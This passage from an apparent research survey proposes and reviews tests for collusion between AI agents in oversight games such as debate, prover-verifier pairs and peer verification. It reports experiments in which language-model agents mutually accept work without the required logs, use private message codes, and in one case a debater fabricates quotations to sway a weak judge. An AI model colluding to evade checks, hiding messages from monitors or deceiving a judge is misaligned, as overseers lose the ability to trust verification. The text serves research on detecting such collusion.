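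Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, compared with runs that had only a public channel, even though the prompt didn't ask the agents to collude. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15. A language model also rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Its ratings rose by at least one point for two models without the instruction and for 15 with it.

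The team calls the first kind of result unprompted collusion, but the count of 11 models is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each model's change was equally likely to be up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more room to communicate.

Coalition advantage is measured by comparison with agents outside the coalition, and a two-agent game has none. Overall regret is easier to adapt, as it can be measured by the number of correct verdicts lost compared with a working check. This measures the damage but doesn't identify the cause, so the experimenter still needs other tests.

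### What each cause predicts

In an oversight game, the possible causes of a degenerate equilibrium predict roughly the following:

| Cause | After one forced deviation | With a fresh opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact that left the pair stuck | No response, or the same response to a harmless disturbance | Newcomer earns more by checking properly |
| Babbling equilibrium | No response | Newcomer can't earn more |
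| Flawed reward | Honest checking earns nothing extra | Newcomer learns to exploit the flaw |
| Strategic collusion | A costly response to the deviator, followed by a return to the old pattern | Newcomer can't earn more if the threat is strong enough |
| In-context adaptation | The agent adjusts to feedback about its own reward, whoever caused it | Newcomer earns more only if the adapted behavior wasn't already the most profitable |

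No one seems to have published a forced-deviation test of a debate or a prover-verifier pair, although a paper on another subject could include one. The two designs below are therefore proposals. Both train a new opponent, whereas Cahyono replaced a partner that had a history.

### Testing a debate

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, no longer point out each other's errors. They remember earlier debates, so retaliation is possible. The experimenter could proceed as follows:

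1. Choose a question that Bob has answered wrongly according to an answer key, and write a short, accurate critique of his error.
2. Show the critique to the judge. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge is the problem, and Alice had nothing to gain from honest criticism.
3. Make three copies of the debate. Replace Alice's next turn with the critique in one copy and with an equally long harmless comment in another. Leave the third copy alone.
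4. Record Bob's rebuttal and how he treats Alice's work in the next few debates.

Bob will probably defend himself anyway, because the judge rewards a good defence. The baseline should therefore be a debater trained on single debates with no memory. If Bob attacked Alice's later work more harshly than this debater does and relented once she stopped criticising him, that would be evidence of retaliation.

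The experimenter also has to work out whether Alice loses more from the retaliation than she gained by deviating. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) does this for trading agents by comparing three runs. In the first, neither agent deviates. In the second, one agent deviates and the other follows its original path. In the third, one agent deviates and the other responds as it has learned to. In a debate, the second run would keep Bob's later turns as they were in the untouched copy. Comparing this run with the untouched copy gives Alice's gain from the critique, and comparing it with the run where Bob responds freely gives her loss from his response.

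For the other test, the experimenter freezes Bob and trains a fresh critic against him with the same judge and reward. If the critic, by pointing out real errors, wins more often than Alice did, Alice and Bob were stuck. The experimenter needs the answer key to check that the errors are real, because a critic can also win by writing at length, as Google DeepMind's debate experiments showed.

Purely constant-sum rewards rule out deterrence, so if the critic finds no gain under them, the likely explanations are a weak search, an unskilled critic or a judge that ignores good criticism.

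### Testing a prover and a verifier

If a pair's verifier accepts every proof, the experimenter forces it to reject one that is wrong according to an answer key. The prover can respond only if it sees and remembers the verdict. If the acceptance is only a habit, the next proofs should look the same as before. A prover that adapts to feedback may write more careful proofs for a while. A prover that retaliates might leave out useful details, which would make the verifier's verdicts less accurate, until the verifier accepts its proofs again.

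As a control, researchers could tell the prover that a technical fault caused the rejection. A prover that punishes the verifier's choices should then continue as usual, whereas one that reacts to rejections by reflex would probably respond as it did before.

Next, the experimenter freezes the prover and trains a fresh verifier. Suppose a verifier that accepts every proof is right 90% of the time. If the fresh verifier reaches 96% accuracy, the proofs contained information that the old verifier was not using. If it stays at 90%, the cause might be a babbling equilibrium.

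A weak search would give the same 90%. To check for this, the experimenter can train a separate classifier on the frozen prover's proofs, using the correct answers as labels. If the classifier does better than 90% on new questions, the fresh verifier missed something it could have learned.

Anil and colleagues reversed this test by freezing the verifier and training the prover. Collusion experiments should include both versions, because a verifier can resist a new prover and still ignore useful information from its old one.

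## Changing the partner

Training a new opponent takes a lot of compute, and a failed search proves little. Cross-play takes less compute because it tests an agent with an existing partner that it has not trained with or has no history with. Self-play tests the agent with its usual partner. If two agents collude with each other but not with new partners, the behavior depends on the pairing. Each may have a strategy for the other, or they may only have adapted to each other.

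### The cross-play gap

Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ pairs, each from its own random seed, and then freezes them. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score when Alice from run $i$ plays with Bob from run $j$. The cross-play gap is the mean self-play score minus the mean cross-play score:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}.$$

Here is an invented example with three runs, where the score is the collusion rate:

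| | Bob from run 1 | Bob from run 2 | Bob from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from run 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alice from run 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alice from run 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The diagonal averages 0.9 and the other six cells average 0.38, so the gap is 0.52. But agents from runs 1 and 3 collude with each other in 70–80% of episodes, and much less often with agents from run 2. The three runs seem to have reached two conventions, which the average alone does not show. Because the six cross-play cells come from only three training runs, a confidence interval should resample whole runs, not single cells.

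Partners that check each other honestly may also work better together than with strangers, so a gap in reward does not show that the check has failed. The experimenter should also use an answer key to compare the pairings, for example on the share of correct verdicts. If models paired with strangers earn less reward but give more accurate verdicts, the original partners were earning their extra reward by checking less accurately.

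### When to bring in the new partner

Drawing a random partner for every training episode prevents a habit from forming around one agent. If the check still fails, the cause must work with every partner in the pool, as a flaw in the reward would. The whole pool can also settle on one convention, so the experimenter should hold back a few agents that never train with the pool. Random partners also make retaliation harder, because an agent that cheats in one episode will probably face a different partner in the next. A pattern that disappears under random partners could therefore have been either a habit or strategic collusion.

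Late replacement swaps one of the two agents after the pattern has formed, which shows whether the remaining agent keeps the behavior. The test measures what that agent carries over from the old pairing and, if it can still learn, how quickly the pattern comes back.

Replacing one model's partner with a model from a different family tests whether the pattern depends on the two models being similar. Two copies of one model may interpret a rule the same way and miss the same errors, so their behavior can match without any coordination. That explanation becomes less likely if the pattern persists with the new partner, although models from different families may still miss some of the same errors.

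### Levers and strangers

Cross-play became a standard test in research on cooperative games. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how an agent can work well with a partner it has never met. In their simplest game, two players each pull one of the same ten levers without communicating. If they both pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

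Two agents that train together learn to pull the same 1-point lever and earn 1.0. Chance determines which of the nine levers they choose. If each is equally likely, agents from different runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, so the cross-play gap is 0.89.

Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, closes this gap. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the expected score when the two players use policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play maximises this score directly. Other-play instead maximises

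$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Lever 7 for one player may now be lever 3 for the other, so an agreement on "lever 7" is worthless. Only the 0.9 lever keeps its identity under every relabelling. Agents trained with other-play pull it and earn 0.9 with partners and strangers alike.

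Hu and colleagues also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. When paired with independently trained partners, agents trained with other-play scored higher than agents trained by self-play.

The lever game shows that a large gap does not prove strategy. An agent that always pulls lever 7 predicts nothing about its partner, yet its gap is close to the largest possible, because the gap measures how well two policies fit together and two constant policies can fit perfectly.

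Relabelling could also serve as a control in an oversight game. Suppose a prover can send several meaningless symbols along with its argument. If the experimenter scrambles these symbols separately for the prover and the verifier in every episode, the pair can't build a private code from them. The experimenter would need to know which labels are interchangeable. This is easy for arbitrary symbols but much harder for ordinary words.

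A gap can remain even after such training. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that other-play may have several equally good solutions that don't work with one another, and that it doesn't choose between them consistently. Two runs can therefore end up with incompatible policies, even though neither relies on arbitrary labels.

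### Pricing programs with a new rival

The pricing programs from earlier sections fail almost as badly as the lever pullers when paired with partners they didn't train with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020, but with 20 prices instead of 15. They measured collusion by profit, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is joint monopoly. Sellers that had trained together averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs.

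The researchers then froze the programs and matched each with a rival from a run that differed only in its random seed. On average, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there when the programs played on until their prices settled. When the new rival also had different costs, the collusion measure was on average 72% lower than in training.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same kind of test on their 1,024 pairs, using an index based on prices. The index averaged 0.669 within the original pairs and 0.134 across 2,000 random matchings, a drop of 80%. The average was still only 0.138 when the matched programs came from pairs that had settled at the same price, so a difference in price alone does not explain the drop.

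The result of this test depends on the starting point. If two pairs have both settled at 1.78, every program in them charges 1.78 again after a round in which both players charged 1.78. A mixed pair that starts at this price therefore stays there, and its cross-play gap is zero. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 possible starting points, and from most of these the mixed pairs must have ended up at other prices. An experimenter should report the gap both for a start at the shared price and for random starts, because the first tests only whether the agents agree on the usual pattern, and the second tests whether they can return to it.

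Both results come from programs whose learning had been switched off. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the sellers keep learning, without further random exploration, collusion returned to a fairly high level, but only after a long time. Calvano and colleagues had already rematched sellers that kept learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the profit gain in that experiment fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

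Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each program has adapted too closely to the rival it trained with. They show two pairs that settled at the same high price but reacted differently to a forced price cut. Overfitting is a convincing description, but it doesn't rule out strategy. As they point out, many schemes of reward and punishment can support the same high price. Strategic sellers from different runs could therefore be just as incompatible.

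In another version, each seller could see only its own previous price. At higher cost levels these sellers still reached high profits, and a new rival made almost no difference. Like the sellers in Courthoud's experiment, they could not punish a price cut, so the small gap is a sign that the rival's behavior is irrelevant to the program, not that the program has learned a robust collusive strategy.

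### Replacing one of two colluding language models

Cahyono asked whether language models in the peer-verification game depend on their partners as much as these pricing programs do. The experiments use a save-and-branch design. Two agents play with the usual reward until they have both accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono then saves their complete history and resumes it several times, changing at most one thing in each branch. One branch might replace an agent, and another might leave the pair unchanged.

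Pairs differ in how quickly they start colluding and in what they have said to each other. Comparing branches of one history removes these differences, although chance still affects what the models write after the branch. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and kept it in the same position under the same name, without telling either agent. The next table gives the results, as percentages of episodes or verdicts, for the five episodes after the reward stopped without notice.

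| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept, original pair | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Both accept, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A colluder accepts, with its old partner | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| The remaining colluder accepts, with a newcomer | 73 | 99 | 56 |
| The newcomer accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-play gap in the first two rows looks as large as possible only because one agent that follows the rule brings the collusion rate to zero, whatever its partner does. In the other rows, the individual rates fall by 15 points for GPT-6-Luna, 1 for DeepSeek and 44 for Gemini. The agent that remembers the earlier episodes keeps most of the behavior when its partner changes.

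The fall for Gemini is still large. A newcomer that insists on the complete log may remind the colluder of the rule, or the colluder may care whether its partner goes along. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Cahyono concludes that the colluder has come to believe that a summary is enough evidence, and that this belief doesn't depend on the partner. This conclusion fits the DeepSeek results better than the Gemini results.

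In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, the remaining colluder read a notice that its partner was a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. It accepted in 106 of 146 verdicts (73%), compared with 107 of 146 (73%) without the notice. An agent relying on an understanding with its old partner should have become more careful, while one that expects any partner to be reasonable about summaries would have no reason to change.

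Cahyono also checked whether the agents were just repeating their earlier behavior. In this control, the histories end before the first mutual acceptance, so they contain mostly rejections, and a new rule allows verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, which shows that a record of mostly rejections doesn't keep an agent rejecting. The result is weaker evidence about agents whose record is full of acceptances, as the colluders' was.

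### How collusion returns while the reward continues

When the reward continued, every newcomer began by rejecting, so no pair colluded in the first episode after the swap, but many colluded soon afterwards. Cahyono counts collusion as re-formed if both agents accept in at least two of the next five episodes. As a baseline, Cahyono wiped both agents' memories in some branches, so that two fresh agents started together. The table includes swaps in which the newcomer was a different model.

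| Remaining colluder | Newcomer | Colluder accepts | Newcomer accepts | Formed again, one colluder kept | Formed again, both fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna | 75% | 40% | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 68% | 75% | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 36% | 40% | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 99% | 79% | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 57% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
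| DeepSeek | Gemini | 95% | 68% | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 81% | 49% | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 79% | 33% | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 92% | 78% | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Across the six pairings of different models, collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. A pair in which one agent already accepts needs only the other agent to start accepting, so collusion should return faster even if the colluder has no influence on the newcomer. The higher rate alone therefore does not show that the colluder recruits the newcomer.

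A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the effect in GPT-6-Luna. The colluder accepted in 75% of verdicts and the newcomer in 40%. If they chose independently, both would accept in 30% of episodes, and both actually accepted in 33%. The newcomer's 40% is also not clearly higher than the 31% for agents in pairs where both were fresh.

The colluder does seem to have influenced Gemini newcomers. Next to a Gemini colluder, they accepted in 49% of their verdicts, compared with 22% for agents in fresh pairs. Next to a DeepSeek colluder, they accepted in 68%, compared with 44% when they started with a fresh DeepSeek agent. The influence could come from the colluder's messages or from the higher shared reward that its acceptances bring, and neither requires the newcomer to predict what the colluder will do.

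The newcomer can also influence the colluder. GPT-6-Luna colluders accepted in 75% of verdicts next to a newcomer of their own model but in only 36% next to a Gemini newcomer. Announcing a new partner made a smaller difference. The gap may come from the kind of evidence that Gemini agents send. An experimenter who tested GPT-6-Luna colluders only with their own model would overestimate how persistent the habit is.

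All these pairs had colluded within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent the behavior is in general. They also come mostly from code tasks. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on database searches, the remaining colluder accepted in 25 of 50 verdicts after the reward stopped, and the newcomer accepted in none.

### A trained reviewer with an untrained peer

Except in the swaps between models, Cahyono's newcomers differ from the colluders only in their memory. Luo and colleagues changed the weights instead, pairing a PROVE-trained agent with an untrained agent of the same model on the task sequences from their main test. The next table shows how often each reviewer accepted without the complete log.

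| | Untrained peer | Trained peer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained reviewer | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| Trained reviewer | 8.5% | 5.5% |

Training the reviewer lowers its rate by about 64 points with either peer. Training the peer lowers the reviewer's rate by about 3 points, and for the untrained reviewer the 95% interval runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 5.5. The reviewer's rate therefore depends far more on its own weights than on its peer's.

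The trained peer almost never accepted the untrained reviewer's work, so a reviewer playing tit-for-tat should have stopped accepting the peer's work. The untrained reviewer kept accepting it at nearly the same rate, which makes tit-for-tat unlikely for this model. A simple expectation of acceptance in return is also unlikely, since ten episodes are enough for that expectation to fade.

The reviewer's continued acceptance doesn't show that it is incapable of strategy. Accepting raises its expected reward whatever the peer does, so an agent that modelled its peer perfectly would also have kept accepting.

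Every time the trained agent accepted without the log, its untrained peer accepted in the same episode, which looks more like coordination. But the overlap may reflect only timing, because the trained agent never accepted without the log in the first three episodes, and untrained agents accept in most of the later ones. An experimenter could test this by comparing the trained agent's verdict in a given episode with the peer's verdict in the same episode of a different run.

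### Debaters from different points in training

Cross-play can also show whether debaters are improving. In self-play, the win rate may stay level because neither debater is learning or because both are improving at the same speed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports matches between debater versions 5% of the training run apart. These matches showed no clear cycling, and they also helped the DeepMind team distinguish the two cases.

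Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed version of Bob, the critic, until about 40% of the way through training. Later versions of Bob lowered the win rate of a fixed version of Alice during roughly the first 25% of training. After those points, the team found no consistent improvement in either role. This fits Alice's accuracy, which also levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

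The comparison wasn't designed to detect collusion and would probably miss it. Versions from neighbouring points of one run have almost the same history, so they would share any private convention. A better test would pair Alice from one seed with Bob from another.

Even then, the experimenter would have to choose the score carefully. Apart from the penalties for length and formatting, the game is constant-sum with any partner, so the cross-play gap in the pair's total reward is always zero. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key can still change. If it rises when the debaters have not trained together, the original pair had settled into arguments that hid the truth from the judge. A threat is unlikely to have sustained those arguments under a constant-sum reward, so the experimenter would first examine whether the two debaters had formed a habit together.

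### Why the gap doesn't identify the cause

Strategic collusion can produce the same large gap as the lever game. Two sellers in one run might each charge 1.80 as long as the other does, and price competitively for good after any other price. Two sellers in a second run might follow the same rule at 1.90. The threat of competitive pricing sustains both arrangements. If the experimenter pairs a seller from the first run with one from the second, they charge 1.80 and 1.90. Each treats the other's price as a breach, and both price competitively from the next round on. The collusion disappears completely, as it does between two pricing programs that have no workable threat.

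Small gaps are equally ambiguous:

| Result | Without opponent modelling | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | The agents have adapted to each other's habits | Each agent's strategy works only with its partner's |
| Little or no gap | The agent ignores its partner, or all runs exploit the same flaw | The agent expects any partner to collude |

Zhou's judge is an example of a shared flaw, since judges from other model families had much the same blind spot. Separate runs may also reach the same convention because they start from the same pretrained model. If every run favored lever 7, partners from different runs would match without having solved the coordination problem.

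A gap can also reflect a newcomer that plays badly. Cahyono tried the save-and-branch design in a simulated market with two GPT-6-Luna sellers. In the three markets where collusion had formed, the original sellers stayed in the collusive price range in all 30 periods after the branch. When a newcomer replaced one seller, prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 periods. But the newcomers started near the highest price they were allowed to charge, which was above the monopoly price. Prices left the collusive range because they rose, so the swap did not restore competition. The peer-verification game avoids this problem because fresh agents reliably reject.

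A large gap is therefore a reason to run the tests from the previous section. If they show that the threat in the pair is too weak to deter deviation from the pattern, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for most of their sellers, a co-adapted habit is the better explanation. If a strong search finds no profitable deviation, strategic collusion remains plausible.

When there is little or no gap, the experimenter needs partners that behave differently from one another, and a reward that makes those differences matter. The experimenter could use the version of the peer-verification game from the section on payoffs in which an agent loses points for accepting without the log. One scripted peer could accept whenever the agent accepted in the previous episode. A second could replay the first peer's verdicts from an earlier run, so it accepts equally often but doesn't respond to the agent.

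An agent that ignores its partner should behave the same way with both peers. If an agent accepts more often with the responsive peer, it has learned that accepting brings something in return, but it could have learned this by trial and error, without representing the peer's policy. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter has to control what information the agent has about its peer before the first episode.

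## Restricting what agents know and remember of each other

An agent's behavior can depend only on information the agent has. An experimenter can remove one piece of information at a time, keep the rest of the game the same, and see when a degenerate equilibrium breaks down. In an oversight game, the four pieces to remove are the partner's messages, the partner's identity, the history the two agents share, and the incentive. Strategic collusion requires each agent to know something about the other, so it should weaken without that knowledge, whereas a habit stored in the weights should survive most of these restrictions.

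### Sending a message and acting on one

Agents can send informative messages that other agents don't use. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which another agent's messages change how an agent behaves.

In their experiment, two learning agents played small games whose payoffs changed at random every round, and each could send the other a symbol before acting. The symbols came to predict the sender's own next action $a$. Lowe and colleagues measured how well a message $m$ did this with

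$$\sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)},$$

which is zero if the message says nothing about the action. In games with two actions per player, the result was 0.202. They then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent could read it. The messages could no longer achieve anything, but the result was still 0.198. It fell to 0.028 when separate networks chose the messages and the actions, so the apparent signalling was mostly a by-product of shared layers.

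When Lowe and colleagues changed the messages sent to trained agents, the receiver's choice stayed practically the same in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. So a transcript in which two models seem to coordinate is weak evidence that either influences the other.

### Replacing a speech in a debate

The same intervention works in a debate. Suppose Alice is about to answer Bob's speech $z$, and $h$ is the debate so far. The experimenter saves her prompt, replaces $z$ with a speech $z'$ from another debate, and samples several replies to each version. The replies then have to be sorted into types $r$, for example by which of her claims Alice defends. If $\pi_A(r \mid h, z)$ is the share of replies of type $r$, the change is

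$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \big|\pi_A(r \mid h, z) - \pi_A(r \mid h, z')\big|.$$

This is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the replacement makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of replies have no type in common.

Replies vary by chance, so even an inattentive Alice would score above zero. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) corrects for this by sampling her replies to the real speech twice. Suppose four of Alice's five replies in the first sample defend her third claim and one repeats her opening. In the second sample the split is three to two, so chance alone gives a distance of 0.2. With the replaced speech the split is one to four, a distance of 0.6 from the first sample. Subtracting the chance distance leaves an effect of 0.4, which the experimenter would average over many turns.

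A speech from another debate concerns a different question, so Alice may just point out that it makes no sense. Denamganaï considered this kind of swap for trading agents and rejected it because a message from another round refers to other prices and events. A single replacement might also imply the same thing as the original. The alternative is to sample several messages that the speaker could have sent at that point and compare the listener's behavior after the original message with its average behavior across the samples. In a debate, Bob would write his speech again several times from the same transcript, so Alice would face sensible objections that differ in content. If Bob raises the same objection every time, even an attentive Alice will score zero, so it is worth checking that his speeches differ.

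Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting a message may make a neural network fail because the input is unusual, even if the message contained nothing useful. Substituting a wrong message can do more harm than deleting it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) shows this for models that exchange vectors instead of text. On a set of natural questions, the receiver's accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with one meant for a different question. Swapping the right message for the wrong one therefore lowered accuracy by 34 points, of which about 8 were the lost benefit of communication and about 26 were damage from the wrong message.

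*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares four conditions: no message, a message of similar length from another example, a message the receiver generated itself, and the real message. The self-generated condition would be useful in debate too. If Alice replies the same way to an objection she wrote herself as she does to Bob's, Bob's contribution isn't adding much.

### Whether trained debaters answer each other

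The evidence on this is indirect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both.

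The judge chose the right answer in 77% of debates. It was right 75% of the time in double consultancy, where it read speeches for both sides from models that never saw their opponent's arguments. One-round debates, which leave no room for a rebuttal, gave the same accuracy as two-round debates.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may not be refuting each other in any meaningful way, or that the judge may not benefit when they do. The transcripts do contain apparent refutations, such as a debater disputing how its opponent read a quotation. The two-point difference is also hard to interpret because the consultants had been trained for a different task. Replacing speeches would help test these explanations. If Alice's second speech doesn't change when the experimenter replaces Bob's opening, she isn't responding to him. If it does change, the experimenter can show the judge the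 real debate with either her actual second speech or the one she wrote in answer to the replacement. If the judge is equally accurate with both, it isn't using the refutation.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports mixed results from later Google DeepMind experiments. With the standard judge, Bob often pointed to steps that Alice had actually skipped, so his critiques must have depended on her solution. With a weakened judge that could not reason at length, he routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttal helped only the weakened judge, and seemed to refocus that judge on mathematical details.

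Neither team replaced a speech and measured how the reply changed, so these results don't show how much trained debaters' replies depend on what the other debater says. This matters for collusion because if Alice's replies don't depend on what Bob says, she can't be rewarding or punishing him within the debate.

### The same words from a different partner

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the partner's identity by keeping the message fixed and changing its label. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studies language models that revise their answers after reading one another's, and reports that identical text influences them differently depending on its stated source. A statement about the source's reliability had more effect than the source's credentials. Any sensible reader might defer to a good source, so this deference isn't evidence of strategy.

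A test for strategy should vary what the agent believes about how its partner will respond. In the peer-verification game, Alice could read before the first episode either that Bob will accept her work if she accepts his, or that his verdicts were fixed in advance. The experimenter would use the reward described in the section on payoffs, where accepting without the log loses points. Alice has no experience of Bob yet, so a difference in her first verdict between the two conditions can't come from trial and error and would be strong evidence of opponent modelling. The descriptions might also hint at what the experimenter wants, so a control group should read the same descriptions of an agent that Alice will never meet.

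Denamganaï compares two listeners, a seller's partner and an outsider. In a simulated auction, two sellers shared a bonus and a secret code in which a message starting with S meant "keep your price" and one starting with L meant "lower your price". Denamganaï later replayed the partner's saved prompts, paraphrasing the message to change its first letter but keep its meaning. The outsider, a fresh copy of the same model, received the same prompts without the private instruction or notes.

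The paraphrase changed the partner's behavior by 0.59 more than the outsider's on the total variation scale (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). When the sellers shared the bonus but had no code, the difference was −0.01. By contrast, a language model that read all the sellers' messages flagged nine of ten markets in which nobody was colluding.

The outsider and the partner both read the paraphrased messages, so any confusion that the paraphrase causes should affect both. But the test detects private codes regardless of their origin, so it would probably also detect the punctuation code that gradient descent produced in the rationalization experiments. The test misses codes carried by the choice of topic. The experimenter also supplied both the code and the speaker's messages here, so the result doesn't show how well the test would find a code that models invent.

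### Taking away the reward

The best evidence on the incentive and the shared history comes from Cahyono, who resumed saved histories of colluding pairs in the peer-verification game with one thing changed. Each figure below is the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log, from 15 histories per model. Cahyono removed the memory when the reward silently stopped.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
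|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops silently | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| All memory removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past chat removed | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private reflections removed | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons for verdicts removed | 26 | 99 | 100 |

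A silent stop removes the feedback, but the agents still have instructions to maximise reward, so they may assume that their verdicts continue to earn points. The notice rules out that assumption. It lowered the rate for GPT-6-Luna in 8 of 15 histories, which could be chance ($p = 0.11$), and hardly affected the other models. When the instruction to maximise reward was also deleted, GPT-6-Luna's rate was 59%.

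The penalty was weaker than it sounds. An agent lost 10 points each time it accepted work without the log. If the peer's work was correct, accepting it also earned 10 points, so the agent ended up with zero, the same as for rejecting it. Rejecting scored higher only when the peer was wrong, and the agents had just four episodes to notice this. The failure of the unexplained penalty is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents respond to incentives.

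The audit message came with the same penalty but also explained that the log had never arrived and that accepting had broken the rule. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, with a drop in all 15 histories. Since the penalty was the same, the explanation must have made the difference. The explanation had much less effect on DeepSeek and Gemini.

Whether collusion persists also depends on the task. In a small test with database searches, five GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop but in only 1 of 25 after the notice.

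### Taking away parts of the memory

Removing only part of the memory affected each model differently, unlike a full wipe. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when the past chat was removed, and mostly stopped when the reasons for earlier verdicts were removed. Gemini's collusion depended partly on the chat. DeepSeek kept colluding almost unchanged whichever part was missing.

The DeepSeek result shows a weakness in removing one part of the memory at a time. If two parts contain the same information, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. GPT-6-Luna shows a milder form of this. Removing only the reflections left it at 66% and removing only the reasons left it at 26%, but removing both brought it down to 3%. The experimenter should therefore also run the test in reverse, giving a memory-wiped agent one part of its record at a time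 to see which is enough to restore the behavior.

Cahyono also limited how far back the agents could remember, using five GPT-6-Luna histories and a silent stop. Pairs with their full history colluded in 18 of the first 25 episodes and 18 of the next 25. Pairs that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 6 of the first 25 and none of the next 25. Pairs that remembered only the last two stopped colluding at once, even though the episodes they remembered initially included a mutual acceptance. In this model, recent cooperation evidently wasn't enough to sustain collusion once the agents could no longer remember the rewarded episodes.

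### A belief about evidence or a pact

Cahyono's explanation is that the agents believe summaries are enough. Alternatively, they could have a pact in which each agent accepts because the other does. They might keep such a pact for the points or out of loyalty to a particular partner, but colluders usually kept accepting after the points had stopped or the partner had left.

A smaller experiment with ten GPT-6-Luna histories tested loyalty more directly. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and an honest "no" took 10 points from the partner. Two agents that protected each other would both have been better off. Colluding agents accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, then told the auditor the truth all 60 times. This is evidence against a pact, although a model might keep a pact about verdicts and still refuse to lie to an auditor.

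The belief explanation also predicts that colluders will stop accepting when they have no evidence. When Cahyono blocked all messages in the same tests, the colluders accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts.

Another possible explanation is that agents simply repeat their earlier verdicts. The inertia control from the previous section counts against this. Over three episodes, agents with a record of mostly rejections accepted in 268 of 270 verdicts once a new rule allowed summaries, compared with 263 of 270 for fresh agents. The control is weakest for DeepSeek, whose histories contained only about two rejections on average. An explicit rule change may also override a habit that would otherwise have continued.

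The repaired channel is a better test of whether agents were just repeating themselves, because those agents had a record of accepting. When the message limit was lifted and Bob's work was faulty for three episodes, colluding GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted it in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini agents accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Colluders that were just repeating themselves would have accepted it much more often.

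This result doesn't distinguish the belief from a pact made for points, because rejecting faulty work earned points for both agents. It also doesn't show that the colluders had gone back to judging each log properly, because all the planted work was faulty and an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Mixing in correct work would fix this.

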